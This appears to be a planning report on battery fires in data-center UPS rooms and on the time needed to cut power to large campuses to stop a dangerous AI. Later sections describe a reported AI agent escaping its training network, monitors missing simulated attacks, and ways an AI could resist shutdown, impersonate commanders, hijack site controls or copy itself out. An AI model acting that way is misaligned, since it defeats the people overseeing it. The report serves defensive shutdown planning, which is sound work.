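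The extinguishing gas had not cooled the batteries, so thermal runaway had continued behind the closed door. The explosion most likely happened because the flammable gas inside had been too concentrated to burn until the open door let in air. The team could not tell this from readings taken outside, and they had no instrument that could measure the gas inside.

All four members of the team were seriously injured. DeCrane (2023), in a presentation for the firefighters' union, adds that four firefighters from another crew were held overnight because of suspected cyanide exposure.

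The team had been careful. It had waited an hour and a half, taken repeated measurements, and consulted the companies responsible for the battery. This is why fire services are now so cautious about opening doors. The fire chiefs' association tells crews never to open a battery unit's doors or remove its panels, even if there is no visible fire.

### What crews do at a battery fire

Most published procedures were written for outdoor battery containers. Crews can usually let one container burn while they protect those around it, because the smoke disperses and there are no people above. A UPS room is inside a building, next to other electrical rooms and perhaps below servers and people. Crews can follow the same sequence there, but several decisions change.

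Crews first assess the fire from outside. The Sacramento departments tell them to park upwind and uphill, keep everyone at least 150 feet (46 meters) away, and ask a site representative what kind of battery is involved. The fire chiefs' association recommends at least 300 feet (91 meters) for large commercial systems.

Inside a data center, a circle of either size could cover most of the building, including the room with the alarm panel. The commander has to decide which walls and floors can serve as a boundary, using the operator's cameras and drawings. Everyone on the floors above should leave, because smoke and gas can spread through shafts and cable openings.

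NFPA 855 is the American standard for installing battery energy storage systems. Its 2026 edition newly requires an emergency response plan that covers firefighters as well as site staff, according to the American Clean Power Association's *Emergency Preparedness for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026). Firefighters must receive training on the plan, and the operator must review it at least once a year.

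According to the industry association, engineers set minimum approach distances for responders by burning a whole battery enclosure in a test. They check whether the heat sends neighboring enclosures into thermal runaway, then adjust the results for wind and other site conditions.

These distances are less reliable indoors. Fire and Rescue NSW's *Lithium-ion batteries and diesel generators in data centres* (2026) notes that such tests are usually done outdoors. In a room, the walls and the layer of hot gas under the ceiling radiate heat back onto the batteries, so the fire may grow faster and last longer. NFPA 855 requires a large-scale test for battery groups above 50 kilowatt-hours, and the batteries serving one San José hall hold about 16 times that.

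**Gas and battery readings.** The Sacramento departments warn that a fire crew's usual four-gas meter doesn't detect everything a lithium battery gives off. The fire chiefs' association adds that one gas can interfere with the sensor for another, and that a thermal camera may not show the true temperature behind a steel casing.

The battery management system, which monitors the cells' voltage and temperature, may be a better source if the fire hasn't damaged it. The operator or manufacturer can often read it remotely. Someone should save these readings before the crew cuts more power, because the monitoring equipment or its network connection may lose power too.

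Crews also need to know which alarm threshold the site uses. French rules for battery-charging rooms set the hydrogen alarm at 1%, a quarter of the lowest concentration that can explode. Fire Rescue Victoria wants ventilation to keep flammable gas below a tenth of the explosive limit, which would be 0.4% for pure hydrogen. A reading of 0.8% would not trigger the alarm under the French rule, even though it is twice Fire Rescue Victoria's limit.

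The next step is to isolate the battery by disconnecting it from its charger and from the equipment it feeds. The fire chiefs' association notes that this may take several switches. The operator should use switches outside the battery room, because a spark from one inside could ignite the gas. Fire Rescue Victoria warns that heat may also have damaged the controls, in which case the operator has to use a breaker further away.

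Ventilation can make a room safer by diluting the gas, or more dangerous by bringing a very rich mixture into the explosive range. The Sacramento departments want crews to have charged hoselines ready before they ventilate or enter.

In a UPS room, the best option is usually an exhaust system that the operator installed for this purpose and can control from outside. Its fans need electricity, so whoever shuts down the building should leave them powered until the commander agrees to turn them off. Without such a system, crews should generally keep the door closed and stay away from it while specialists decide what to do.

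Fire Rescue Victoria asks designers to calculate how many failed batteries it would take to create an explosive atmosphere if both the ventilation and the sprinklers stopped working. That number belongs in the pre-incident plan, since a commander cannot work it out during a fire.

At an outdoor site, the fire chiefs' association tells crews to cool the neighboring containers with water and let the burning one burn out. Water sprayed on the burning container doesn't get through the steel casing to the cells, and has only delayed the loss of the whole unit.

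Indoors, the room itself needs cooling. Bizo writes that extinguishing gases, popular in data centers, delay thermal runaway by only a few minutes, and only sustained cooling can stop it from spreading. If tests show that the fire will stay in one cabinet, he recommends enough water for at least an hour. If it could spread, he multiplies the expected duration by the number of cabinets.

Fire Rescue Victoria expects sprinklers in data halls to deliver 8 or 12 millimeters of water a minute. At the higher rate, a room of 158 square meters would need about 114 cubic meters an hour, nearly twice what the single hydrant at Strasbourg could supply, according to BEA-RI. Fire engines can pump extra water into the sprinkler system from outside, so nobody has to carry a hose into the room.

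The Sacramento fire departments tell crews to stay out of a commercial battery building unless a site representative authorizes entry. Crews may enter without authorization if they could still save someone inside, but they must weigh the risk first. Otherwise, they wait until a representative arrives, so access delays matter even more at a battery fire than in other data center emergencies.

Waiting out a battery fire can take days. In September 2026, firefighters in La Verne, California, spent more than three days managing thermal runaway at a battery storage facility while toxic gas kept nearby residents away, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. Li-ion battery fire burns for days, forces hundreds to evacuate* (2026).

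Letting a battery burn out is a much harder choice inside a building. Fire and Rescue NSW prefers battery rooms with walls that resist fire for four hours, but it warns that lithium fires may get hotter than the temperatures used in the standard test for those walls. The commander may have to attack the fire from outside the room, or give up that part of the building and protect the rest.

Stranded energy in a burned battery can restart the fire, so firefighters need to keep watching it. For home batteries, the Sacramento departments require at least 45 minutes in which the battery stays at normal temperature with no smoke or hissing. The fire chiefs' association says manufacturers may recommend letting a pack cool for 12 hours or more. A data center has far more cells than a house, so 45 minutes would be much too short. The industry association says the fire department is not responsible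 for removing damaged batteries, and it wants the site's decommissioning plan to include procedures for removing them.

### Hose streams and live equipment

Water is the best way to cool a battery, but it conducts electricity. Fire services have worried about this danger for a century, and researchers have measured it.

Vyto Babrauskas, a fire safety scientist, reviews the tests in Fire Engineering's *Water Streams, Power Lines, and Shock*. In the only modern study he covers, researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF sprayed live equipment in the early 1990s and measured the current that came back through the water. They used salty harbor water and very pure tap water. The water American fire crews normally use falls between the two.

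A current of 1 milliampere is enough to startle somebody but not to injure them. With a spray nozzle 1 meter away, producing that current through harbor water took 330,000 volts. Babrauskas estimates that ordinary American tap water would require about 500,000 volts. He concludes that at 480 volts or less, the usual range inside buildings, a nozzle would have to be within a hand's length of the equipment to give a shock.

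A spray is safer than a solid jet because it consists of separate drops. A solid jet can act like a wire near the nozzle, and an upper limit on the current is:

I = V × σ × A ÷ L

V is the voltage to ground, σ is the conductivity of the water, A is the cross-sectional area of the jet and L is its length. For a jet 25 millimeters wide of the most conductive water in Babrauskas's normal American range (0.08 siemens per meter), the limit is about 11 milliamperes at 1 meter from a 480-volt system and about 1.2 milliamperes at 9 meters.

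On a 13,800-volt system, the same jet could carry up to about 35 milliamperes at 9 meters, enough to lock a person's muscles. The actual current should be lower because the jet breaks up in flight, but relying on that during a fire would be unsafe.

Official distances are therefore much longer than the tested ones. *Universal response tactics electricity* (2023), from the American branch of the utility National Grid, gives the rule.

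| Source | Nozzle | Distance | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINTEF tests, reported by Fire Engineering | Spray | 1 m | Salty water, up to 330,000 volts, current of no more than 1 mA |
| Fire Engineering | Any | 4 ft (1.2 m) | General minimum distance between people and high-voltage lines |
| National Grid | 30-degree fog at 100 psi, never a straight stream | 30 ft (9 m) | Protecting things near live equipment when water is unavoidable |

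National Grid's rule leaves a safety margin for mistakes, such as a nozzle on the wrong setting or an unchecked voltage, and it is the better rule for medium-voltage switchgear. In a UPS room, where the voltage is usually 480 volts or less, a crew that sprayed only from at least 9 meters away might not be able to fight the fire at all.

The safety of using water near live equipment depends on the conditions as well as the distance. NSW Rural Fire Service's *Electrical Incidents* allows it only with special precautions, including a known voltage, fresh water, a fog nozzle and an insulated surface to stand on. The City of Phoenix warns its firefighters that wet ground makes it more dangerous to stand near a fallen line, and that a dead line can become live again through backfeed. In a data center, a firefighter standing in runoff that has reached a live cabinet could get a shock even if the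 current through the hose was harmless.

The tests also used alternating current, while batteries supply direct current. Direct current is usually less dangerous to people at the same amperage, so the tested distances are probably safe for batteries too. But a crew can't turn off the cells inside a battery the way it can turn off the grid supply to a cabinet.

Babrauskas makes an exception for electrical arcs, which firefighters saw in the power room at Strasbourg. An arc gets its energy from the current, so water won't stop it and the operator has to cut the power first.

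Firefighters in Hillsboro, Oregon, faced a similar problem on May 22, 2025, at a data center owned by Digital Realty. They heard small explosions behind doors on the second floor, and opened the doors to find smoke from floor to ceiling and a bank of electrical cabinets on fire. CRN's *Authorities*, which draws on the fire investigator's report, says the equipment was still live. The crew kept the fire down with several carbon dioxide and dry-chemical extinguishers while it waited for somebody to turn off the power.

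This worked, and the fire stayed in one room of about 1,700 square feet (158 square meters). Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to about $250,000. The building lost power for hours, but the published accounts don't give the time between the firefighters' arrival and the power cut.

The first reports described a battery fire. The investigator later traced the fire to a UPS power cabinet, which contains electronics for converting power, and Risk Logic reports that Digital Realty ruled out lithium-ion batteries as the cause. Extinguishers were a reasonable choice for burning plastic and live electronics, but they would have done little against thermal runaway. The crew could not have known which kind of fire it was facing, since both can produce dark smoke and popping sounds. Opening the doors could have killed them if the room had been full of battery gas.

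Risk Logic recommends a power-isolation plan that lets responders turn off the affected equipment quickly without disabling the backup equipment beside it. Such a plan could have shortened the wait and reduced the wider outage at Hillsboro.

### Battery rooms at Clichy and Daejeon

Thermal runaway can last a long time indoors, as two fires show. At Clichy, near Paris, the automatic sprays ran out of water, while firefighters at Daejeon, South Korea, deliberately used as little water as they could.

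The Clichy fire broke out in late April 2023 at a data center run by Global Switch. A cooling pipe burst and flooded the floor above the battery room with 20 centimeters of water, which leaked onto UPS cabinets and lithium batteries below. *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025), by the regional environment authority DRIEAT Île-de-France, gives the operator's explanation that the UPS cabinets lacked the cable-entry seals their manufacturer recommended.

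Water therefore started a battery fire, which firefighters then needed water to control. Spraying batteries that are still intact can keep them cool, but it may also cause a short circuit if water gets inside, especially if heat has damaged their seals. The operator should have every battery that got wet inspected before reconnecting it, even if it looks undamaged.

The room had a water mist system whose tank did not refill automatically. The tank was empty after two hours, so the Paris fire brigade began using its own hoses. Thermal runaway lasted ten hours. Explosions shook the neighboring walls, and the brigade reported hydrogen.

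Global Switch said continuous mist would have prevented the runaway. A larger water supply would probably have helped, but nobody has tested this claim, and water had already got into the equipment.

In a later study of a battery-room fire, the company's consultants calculated that the fire would last 119 minutes and that the walls would hold for 120. The inspectors objected that the software was designed mainly for warehouse fires and didn't model thermal runaway. The study also used no measurements from the fire that had just happened, which had lasted five times as long as the calculated one. A fire service that relied on the study could have put a crew in the next room much too early.

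The operator's inventory was no more reliable. On November 14, 2023, Global Switch declared 1,428 kilowatts of charging capacity for lithium batteries. Nine days later, its file listed 20,800 kilowatts for what appears to be the same category. The inspectors said they couldn't tell what was on the site and proposed a fine of €15,000. A fire crew arriving at night has little chance of learning how many batteries a data center has if the authority that licenses it can't find out.

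The affected rooms were still out of service when the inspectors visited in October 2024, 18 months after the fire.

The Daejeon fire started at about 8:20 p.m. on September 26, 2025, in a government data center where contractors were disconnecting power to replace old batteries. The local fire service said it started in a fifth-floor data processing room. Talib (2025) writes in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* that it began in the basement, where workers were moving the batteries, but the fire service's account is more credible because its crews were there.

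The batteries were reportedly NMC, and some were 11 years old. They stood within 60 centimeters of live servers. Talib adds that electrical surges during disconnection can damage cells and set off thermal runaway. An emergency shutdown should therefore start with the breakers the operator normally uses and leave battery cables to specialists.

The Asia Business Daily reports that firefighters limited their use of water because large amounts could have destroyed national data. They used carbon dioxide and other gases instead, which slowed the work. The flames came back, so crews separated the batteries and applied a small amount of water. About 170 personnel with 63 vehicles took 9 hours and 50 minutes to control the main fire.

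The newspaper's first report gave 192 battery packs, while later accounts gave 384. Firefighters declared the fire completely out at about 6 p.m. on September 27, some 22 hours after it began. According to The Asia Business Daily, they then kept the batteries in tanks of water for two to three days in case they reignited.

Firefighters limited their use of water, but Talib reports that about 858 terabytes were still permanently lost from a government storage system that had no copy elsewhere. Using less water may have saved other servers in the building, and it is impossible to know how much sooner more water would have ended the fire. But gas could not cool the cells, so limiting the water probably gave the fire more time to reach the equipment that firefighters were trying to protect.

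An incident commander shouldn't have to make that choice alone at night. The operator could tell the fire service in advance whether any room holds the only copy of some data, or, preferably, back that data up elsewhere.

### Shutting down a site around a battery fire

A battery fire limits where people can go, but they can do much of the shutdown from elsewhere. The utility can open its breakers outside the site, and the operator may be able to open its own switchgear from a control room. Engineers can also shut down the servers over the network while it still has power.

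| Equipment | Access during the fire | What responders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Burning battery | None, possibly for days | Separate it from the UPS at a breaker outside the room; its charge remains |
| UPS cabinets in the same room or next door | Usually none until the gas and heat have gone | Open the breakers on either side of the UPS, or press an emergency power off button that is outside the danger area |
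| Medium-voltage switchgear in the building | Depends on smoke, gas and shared walls | Open it remotely, or disconnect the building at the customer substation |
| Generators outdoors | Often possible from upwind | Disable those outside the danger area by hand and the others from the control room, if it has that function |
| Servers in nearby halls | Unsafe if smoke or gas has spread | Shut them down over the network |
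| Grid supply | Unaffected at the upstream substation | Ask the utility to open every line |

Generators may cause the most trouble because their emergency stops could be inside the danger area that crews have to avoid. If the battery room were beside the middle of the 160-meter row of 21 generators in the San José example, a danger area extending 46 meters would cover about 12 generators, and one extending 91 meters would cover them all. The commander could approve a shorter distance if a solid wall separated the generators from the battery room, or the operator could stop the generators remotely.

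If neither is possible, the operator can open a breaker between the generators and the building, provided the site has one outside the danger area. The engines would keep running but no longer supply the servers. Crews could shut the engines off later, or let them run out of fuel if the fire could not reach the tanks.

A fire in one UPS room also doesn't stop the servers, because they can draw power from another chain of equipment. In the San José design, somebody still has to turn off the hall's other four chains, which may be in neighboring rooms. A government that wants to stop a computation may do so fastest by disconnecting the whole building from outside and letting the remaining batteries run down.

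Cutting power in stages is better for firefighters. The exhaust fans, gas detectors, cameras and electric fire pumps should stay on for as long as the commander needs them. If their circuits pass through the burning UPS room, the commander may have to choose between keeping the fans running and removing the current that feeds the fire.

Until specialists have removed the damaged batteries, nobody else can enter the burned rooms to lock out, test or ground equipment, so those rooms can't be made electrically safe. Crews can still make other parts of the building safe if they can isolate every cable that comes from those rooms. On a campus where each building has its own power supply, the fire need not delay the shutdown of the other buildings, though it may occupy the few engineers needed for both jobs.

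## How long a forced shutdown of a large campus would take

Nobody appears to have published timings for the shutdown of a large data center campus, either in an emergency or in an exercise. In March 2025, Jasen Dodson told IAFF that even Loudoun County had not had a serious data center fire and that its calls tended to be for small electrical ones. An estimate for a campus therefore has to add up the times for the separate jobs.

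The example here is a campus with eight buildings. If each were the size of the Microsoft building described earlier, the campus could use up to 384 megawatts and would have 160 generators. The staff have left or refuse to help, so crews of two qualified engineers have to come from elsewhere, with firefighters or police to get them in. The starting assumptions are:

- 45 minutes for the crews to reach the site;
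- 15 minutes to get from the gate to the first electrical rooms;
- 25 minutes for one crew to disconnect one building;
- 10 minutes for the batteries in the last building to run down.

The 25 minutes consist of about 13 to disable the generators, 10 to open the switchgear and 2 to drive to the next building. The total is:

time = travel + entry + (buildings per crew × time per building) + batteries

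Two crews have four buildings each, so they need 45 + 15 + (4 × 25) + 10 = 170 minutes. Eight crews have one building each and need 95 minutes. Both times are measured from when the crews set off to when the last server loses power.

### Which jobs can overlap

Crews can travel while the decision to cut the power is still being made. At Pangyo, 93 minutes passed between the start of the fire and the request for a power cut. With a decision that slow, the whole operation would take two crews 263 minutes if they waited at their depots, but 218 minutes if they set off at once and waited at the gate. Sending crews early wastes very little if the alarm turns out to be false.

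A decision about a dangerous AI system could take much longer than one about a fire, because officials first have to work out what is attacking them. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack. They needed to know who was responsible before they could settle on an international response. About a week of game time after the attack began, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The exercise's designers chose that interval, so it doesn't measure how long identification would really take, but even a one-day delay would be much longer than all the electrical work.

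The batteries in each building run down while the crew works in the next, so only the last building's batteries add to the total time.

Some jobs have to be done in order. A crew has to get through the gate before it can start on the generators, and it has to disable a building's generators before anyone disconnects that building from the grid.

The utility can save time by taking over the switching. Its control room can identify the lines while the crews are still on the road. The crews then only have to disable generators, which takes about 15 minutes per building including the drive. When they finish the last building, the utility opens every line in perhaps two minutes. Two crews would need 45 + 15 + (4 × 15) + 2 + 10 = 132 minutes, 38 minutes less than before.

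The disadvantage of waiting for the utility is that every server stays on until the end. If the crews disconnect each building as they go, two buildings are off after 95 minutes, four after 120, six after 145 and all eight after 170. Waiting is better for stopping a computation that runs across the whole campus, but if the commander knows the problem is in one building, the crews should start there and disconnect it themselves.

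### What makes the most difference

Evidence in earlier sections provides ranges that can replace some of the assumptions. The table changes one part at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Part | Assumed | Range | Basis for the range | Total with two crews | Total with eight crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 45 min | 30–120 min | PG&E's average response; Michigan's metropolitan limit | 155–245 min | 80–170 min |
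| Entry | 15 min | 10–30 min | Estimates for a prepared and an unprepared visit | 165–185 min | 90–110 min |
| Work per building | 25 min | 20–40 min | Estimates for generators and switchgear, in a hurry and at an unfamiliar site | 150–230 min | 90–110 min |
| Batteries | 10 min | 6–31 min | The San José design at full and low load | 166–191 min | 91–116 min |

Travel has the largest effect in both columns. With two crews, the work inside the buildings matters nearly as much, because each extra minute per building adds four minutes to the total, compared with one minute with eight crews.

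Each additional crew saves less time. One crew would need 270 minutes for the campus, two would need 170, four would need 120 and eight would need 95. A ninth crew would save no time unless two crews could share a building, which is often possible because one can disable generators while the other prepares the switchgear.

Eight crews could finish in 66 minutes if everything in the table went well, but two crews would take 341 minutes, or nearly six hours, if everything went badly. The bad outcomes are likely to occur together. A storm that delays the crews may also keep the site's own specialists at home, which makes entry slower and leaves nobody to explain the equipment.

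The shutdown time depends even more on the number of crews at larger campuses. A one-gigawatt campus would have about 21 of the 48-megawatt buildings. Under the same assumptions, eight crews would take 145 minutes to shut it down and two would take 345. Crews could shut down a campus with its own power plant faster if a few large breakers connect the plant to all the data halls.

An operator could test most of these figures without switching anything off. Crews would travel to the site, get through the gate, find each generator and breaker, and point to the control they would use. The exercise would measure travel time, entry time and most of the work time per building, and show whether the drawings are right. California may give operators a reason to hold such exercises. In September 2026 its governor ordered officials to advance a shutdown mechanism for the most capable AI models and to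 check regularly that it works, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

### Three cases

The example so far assumes that outsiders do the work with equipment they can trust. The estimates change considerably if the staff help or if somebody has tampered with the site's controls.

| Case | Servers off | Electrically safe, apart from the batteries |
|---|---|---|
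| Staff cooperate at once | 25 minutes to 2½ hours | 6 to 27 hours |
| Staff are absent or refuse | 1 to 6 hours | 7 to 30 hours |
| Nobody can trust the site's controls or communications | 2 to 8 hours | 8 to 32 hours |

All of these are estimates, and the time starts when someone gives the order. The next few paragraphs explain the figures.

If the staff cooperate, nobody has to travel or get past the guards, and the utility can open the lines. With a pair of engineers in each building, shutting off the generators takes about 15 minutes, opening the lines takes 2, and the batteries take at least 6. At night there may be only one pair on the whole campus, who would need two hours to shut off the generators. The batteries could then last another half hour.

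The times in the table are for staff who only cut the power. Cooperating staff can usually stop the servers sooner by shutting them down over the network or turning off the UPS output. Even with the servers off, staff still have to disable the generators and disconnect the grid, or someone could turn the servers on again.

**Staff are absent or refuse.** The range runs from the best total above, 66 minutes, to the worst, 341 minutes. If the company refuses, the government may first need a court order, and the times in the table don't include the hours needed to get one.

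Refusal also means the crews have to leave guards behind. Posting one guard at each switchgear room and one at each row of generators would take 16 people for eight buildings, or 48 to cover three shifts a day.

In the worst case, nobody can get into the campus. The utility could still disconnect the grid supply, but a campus with fuel stocks like those planned in California would run on its generators for one to three days at full load, even if police turned away fuel tankers. Cutting off grid power and fuel deliveries is therefore far too slow for most emergencies, though it does give the company a reason to negotiate.

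When nobody can trust the controls, as at a utility whose computers have been broken into, crews have to work every switch by hand and check the result themselves. This might take 40 to 60 minutes per building instead of 25. The lower end of the range assumes eight crews on an otherwise normal night, and the upper end assumes two crews that need three hours to arrive because of a wider attack.

The commander needs a way to give orders that doesn't depend on the site's network, such as radios brought by the responders or people carrying written messages between buildings. Crews should also know before they leave which orders to accept, because an AI system that could imitate the commander's voice could more easily send a crew home than stop it at the switchgear.

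Making the campus electrically safe takes much longer than turning off the servers, and that time depends less on who cooperates. The medium-voltage board in one building would take an estimated 50 to 75 minutes. Each of the building's 20 generators and roughly 40 UPS systems also needs its own lock, tag and test, which adds five hours at five minutes each. One crew would therefore need about six hours per building, so eight crews could finish the campus in about six hours and two crews in about 24.

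The batteries would still hold charge. If the five halls in each building had batteries like those at San José, one 500-kilowatt load bank would take nearly three days to discharge all 40 sets from full. Discharging them would take less time if they had already run the servers, but technicians would still have to deal with the remaining charge.

### Several campuses at once

A government might want to turn off several campuses because the same AI system runs on all of them, or because it doesn't know which one the system is using. The government could then run out of qualified people.

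Suppose a region has eight crews and four campuses like the one in the example. If two crews go to each campus, all four are off after 170 minutes. If all eight crews deal with one campus at a time, and each journey takes 45 minutes, the campuses are off after 95, 180, 265 and 350 minutes. Spreading the crews out is much better when every campus matters, and sending them all to one campus is better only if officials know which campus to shut down first.

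Nobody seems to have published how many people in any region could safely do this work. IAFF cites commercial counts of 5,381 data centers in the United States and 336 in Canada in 2024, many of them presumably small. Data center operators employ most of the people who know the equipment, so a plan for several campuses depends heavily on the operators' cooperation. Utility crews could help, unless they were busy restoring power elsewhere after an attack.

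The grid also limits how fast the power can be cut. Generation and consumption have to match at every moment, so power plants have to reduce their output quickly when a large load disappears. Four of these campuses at full load would use about 1,500 megawatts, the amount that dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2024. Ten would use about 3,800 megawatts, as much as dropped off in July 2026.

The grid operator would probably prefer to disconnect the campuses one after another. If it asked for ten minutes between them, the tenth would lose its grid supply 90 minutes after the first, which would give an AI system running on all ten that long to react, for instance by moving its work elsewhere.

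The better plan is to disable the generators at every campus before disconnecting any of them. Meanwhile, the grid operator can prepare the power plants. It can then disconnect the campuses as close together in time as the grid allows. This plan needs one person to coordinate all the sites and a way to make the faster crews wait for the slowest. An official with authority over only one utility or one state couldn't do that alone.

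### Stopping the software instead

An AI company can normally stop its own model much faster than anyone can cut the power. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Eight crews would take an estimated 95 minutes to shut down a large campus, about 160 times as long.

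凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software checks a model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because computers keep a temporary copy of these permissions.

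If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. The equivalent in a power system would be a breaker that opens when its control signal fails. Data centers use almost the opposite design, since their generators start when the grid fails.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the job's shutdown. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

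Two crews could have disconnected the example campus in about the same time. OpenAI announced Control Room several weeks after this incident, so the delay may not reflect how fast the company is now. The incident still shows that a software stop can fail even when the company owns the computers, has noticed the problem and wants the model off.

If OpenAI's staff don't identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes of receiving it, they have to pause the activity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. At worst, the activity would stop about 31 minutes after the alert. The company eventually wants the most serious alerts to stop a model without waiting for a person.

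Like any other kind of shutdown, a power cut depends on someone noticing the problem, since officials won't order one for a danger they don't know about. Monitoring can miss such dangers. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each through the monitor ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

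Control Room also covers only part of what OpenAI runs. It applies to all research on the company's most capable models, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline. Neither would cover a copy of a model on somebody else's servers, because the copy could run without authorization from OpenAI's software.

Companies and researchers have proposed ways to stop AI systems at points other than the power supply. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, discusses options at each layer of the technology and compares them with the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the passwords and keys an AI agent needs to work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid license. Such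 chips could stop a stolen model without anyone going to the building, but only if the thief was using them and couldn't defeat the license check.

### A power cut as a last resort against AI

The main argument for being able to cut the power is that it works even if the software doesn't respond to a stop command. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* explains that a system pursuing a task will often do better at it if it prevents its operator from shutting it down. A program with that incentive might interfere with a software stop, but it can't run on a processor without electricity.

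The argument holds for the servers but not for the equipment around them. Many breakers, doors and generators have computers in their controls, and responders reach each other by telephone. An AI that had broken into these systems could slow the crews down without touching the circuit that supplies it. The most dependable controls are the ones people work by hand, such as the emergency stops on the generators and the switches that crews can lock open. For an AI emergency, the two to eight hours in the table's last row are therefore a safer basis for planning than the shorter times for a trusted site.

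A power cut also works when the company itself is the problem. OpenAI decides whether to use Control Room, and a company that refused a legal order could leave its model running. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to a RAND paper about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent AI, makes a similar point. Defenses that could stop such an AI from doing harm would also protect against a hostile government or a company using an obedient AI to take power. The essay is more doubtful than RAND that anyone can build them.

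The most obvious objection is that a forced shutdown is too slow to stop a model from being copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It could be copied in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data center. The crews in the example would not have arrived by then.

Disconnecting the data cables can take only a few minutes if the staff or the telephone companies cooperate, and it stops the model from copying itself or acting outside the site while crews cut the power. It also disables cameras and remote controls that the responders may want to use, so the commander has to time it carefully. If an AI system is already using those controls, there is less reason to wait.

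The harm a shutdown does to other people depends on who uses the campus. A day without power could affect few outsiders if one company uses the campus only to train AI models, but it could take hospitals, banks and emergency services offline if the campus rents computers to thousands of businesses. Operators could reduce the harm by telling the authorities in advance which buildings run essential services, and by keeping those services separate from the largest AI systems.

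The shutdown could also hurt the responders. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper on the most extreme emergencies, repeats an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passed through Loudoun County's data centers in 2016. That figure is old and was always rough, but a government that turned off the whole county might lose the communications it needed to deal with the AI. Vermeer's test for another drastic measure also applies here, which is that it must damage the AI's plans more than it damages people's ability to fight back.

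The hardest objection to answer is that **the system may be running somewhere else**. Large models run in data centers around the world, and the company that made a model may not control all of them, according to experts cited by Stan. Suppose an AI system is running on five campuses and crews have a 90 percent chance of turning off each one in time. If the outcomes are independent, the crews have a 59 percent chance of turning off all five. With ten campuses, that chance falls to 35 percent.

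For this reason, Vermeer leaves power cuts out of the analysis. The paper considers an AI that has spread around the world, and looks at three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. All three look worse than a power cut wherever a power cut is possible:

- Nuclear weapons exploded in space would produce pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other countries might take them for the start of a nuclear war. A metal building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so some data centers might survive while the power grid around them failed.
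- Shutting down the internet would mean disabling a network built to survive damage, with more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Attacking the system that translates website names into addresses might be easier, but stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all.
- Specialized AI programs could compete with the rogue system for computers or try to delete it. These programs don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too.

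Vermeer writes that where officials can identify specific targets, they might cut the power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using nuclear weapons. Cutting the power is a local measure that works against a system whose location people know.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, because a weaker system wouldn't justify a power cut and a stronger one would probably have spread already. Even then, they find that US officials couldn't legally cut the power quickly, and they call disconnecting a data center from the grid "at best a weak backstop". If the company refuses, they expect the government would have to go to court.

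Colgan and colleagues are right that cutting the grid supply alone would not be enough, because the generators would start. But backup power is easier to solve than the other problems they describe. A crew can disable the generators first, and the estimates above suggest that this takes hours rather than days if the crew can get in. Better electrical preparation would not help officials find an AI system whose location they don't know. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

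Training the largest models takes many chips with very fast connections between them, and few sites have enough. Someone who copied a half-trained model could run it on far fewer machines, but would need another large campus to continue the training at the same speed. A power cut is therefore more likely to stop a training run than a finished model that is already in use elsewhere.

A power cut also leaves the model on the site's disks. Vermeer points out that shutting down the internet would likewise contain a rogue AI without destroying it. The guards have to stay at the switchgear and the generators until investigators have secured or erased the disks, because anyone who restored the power could restart the model.
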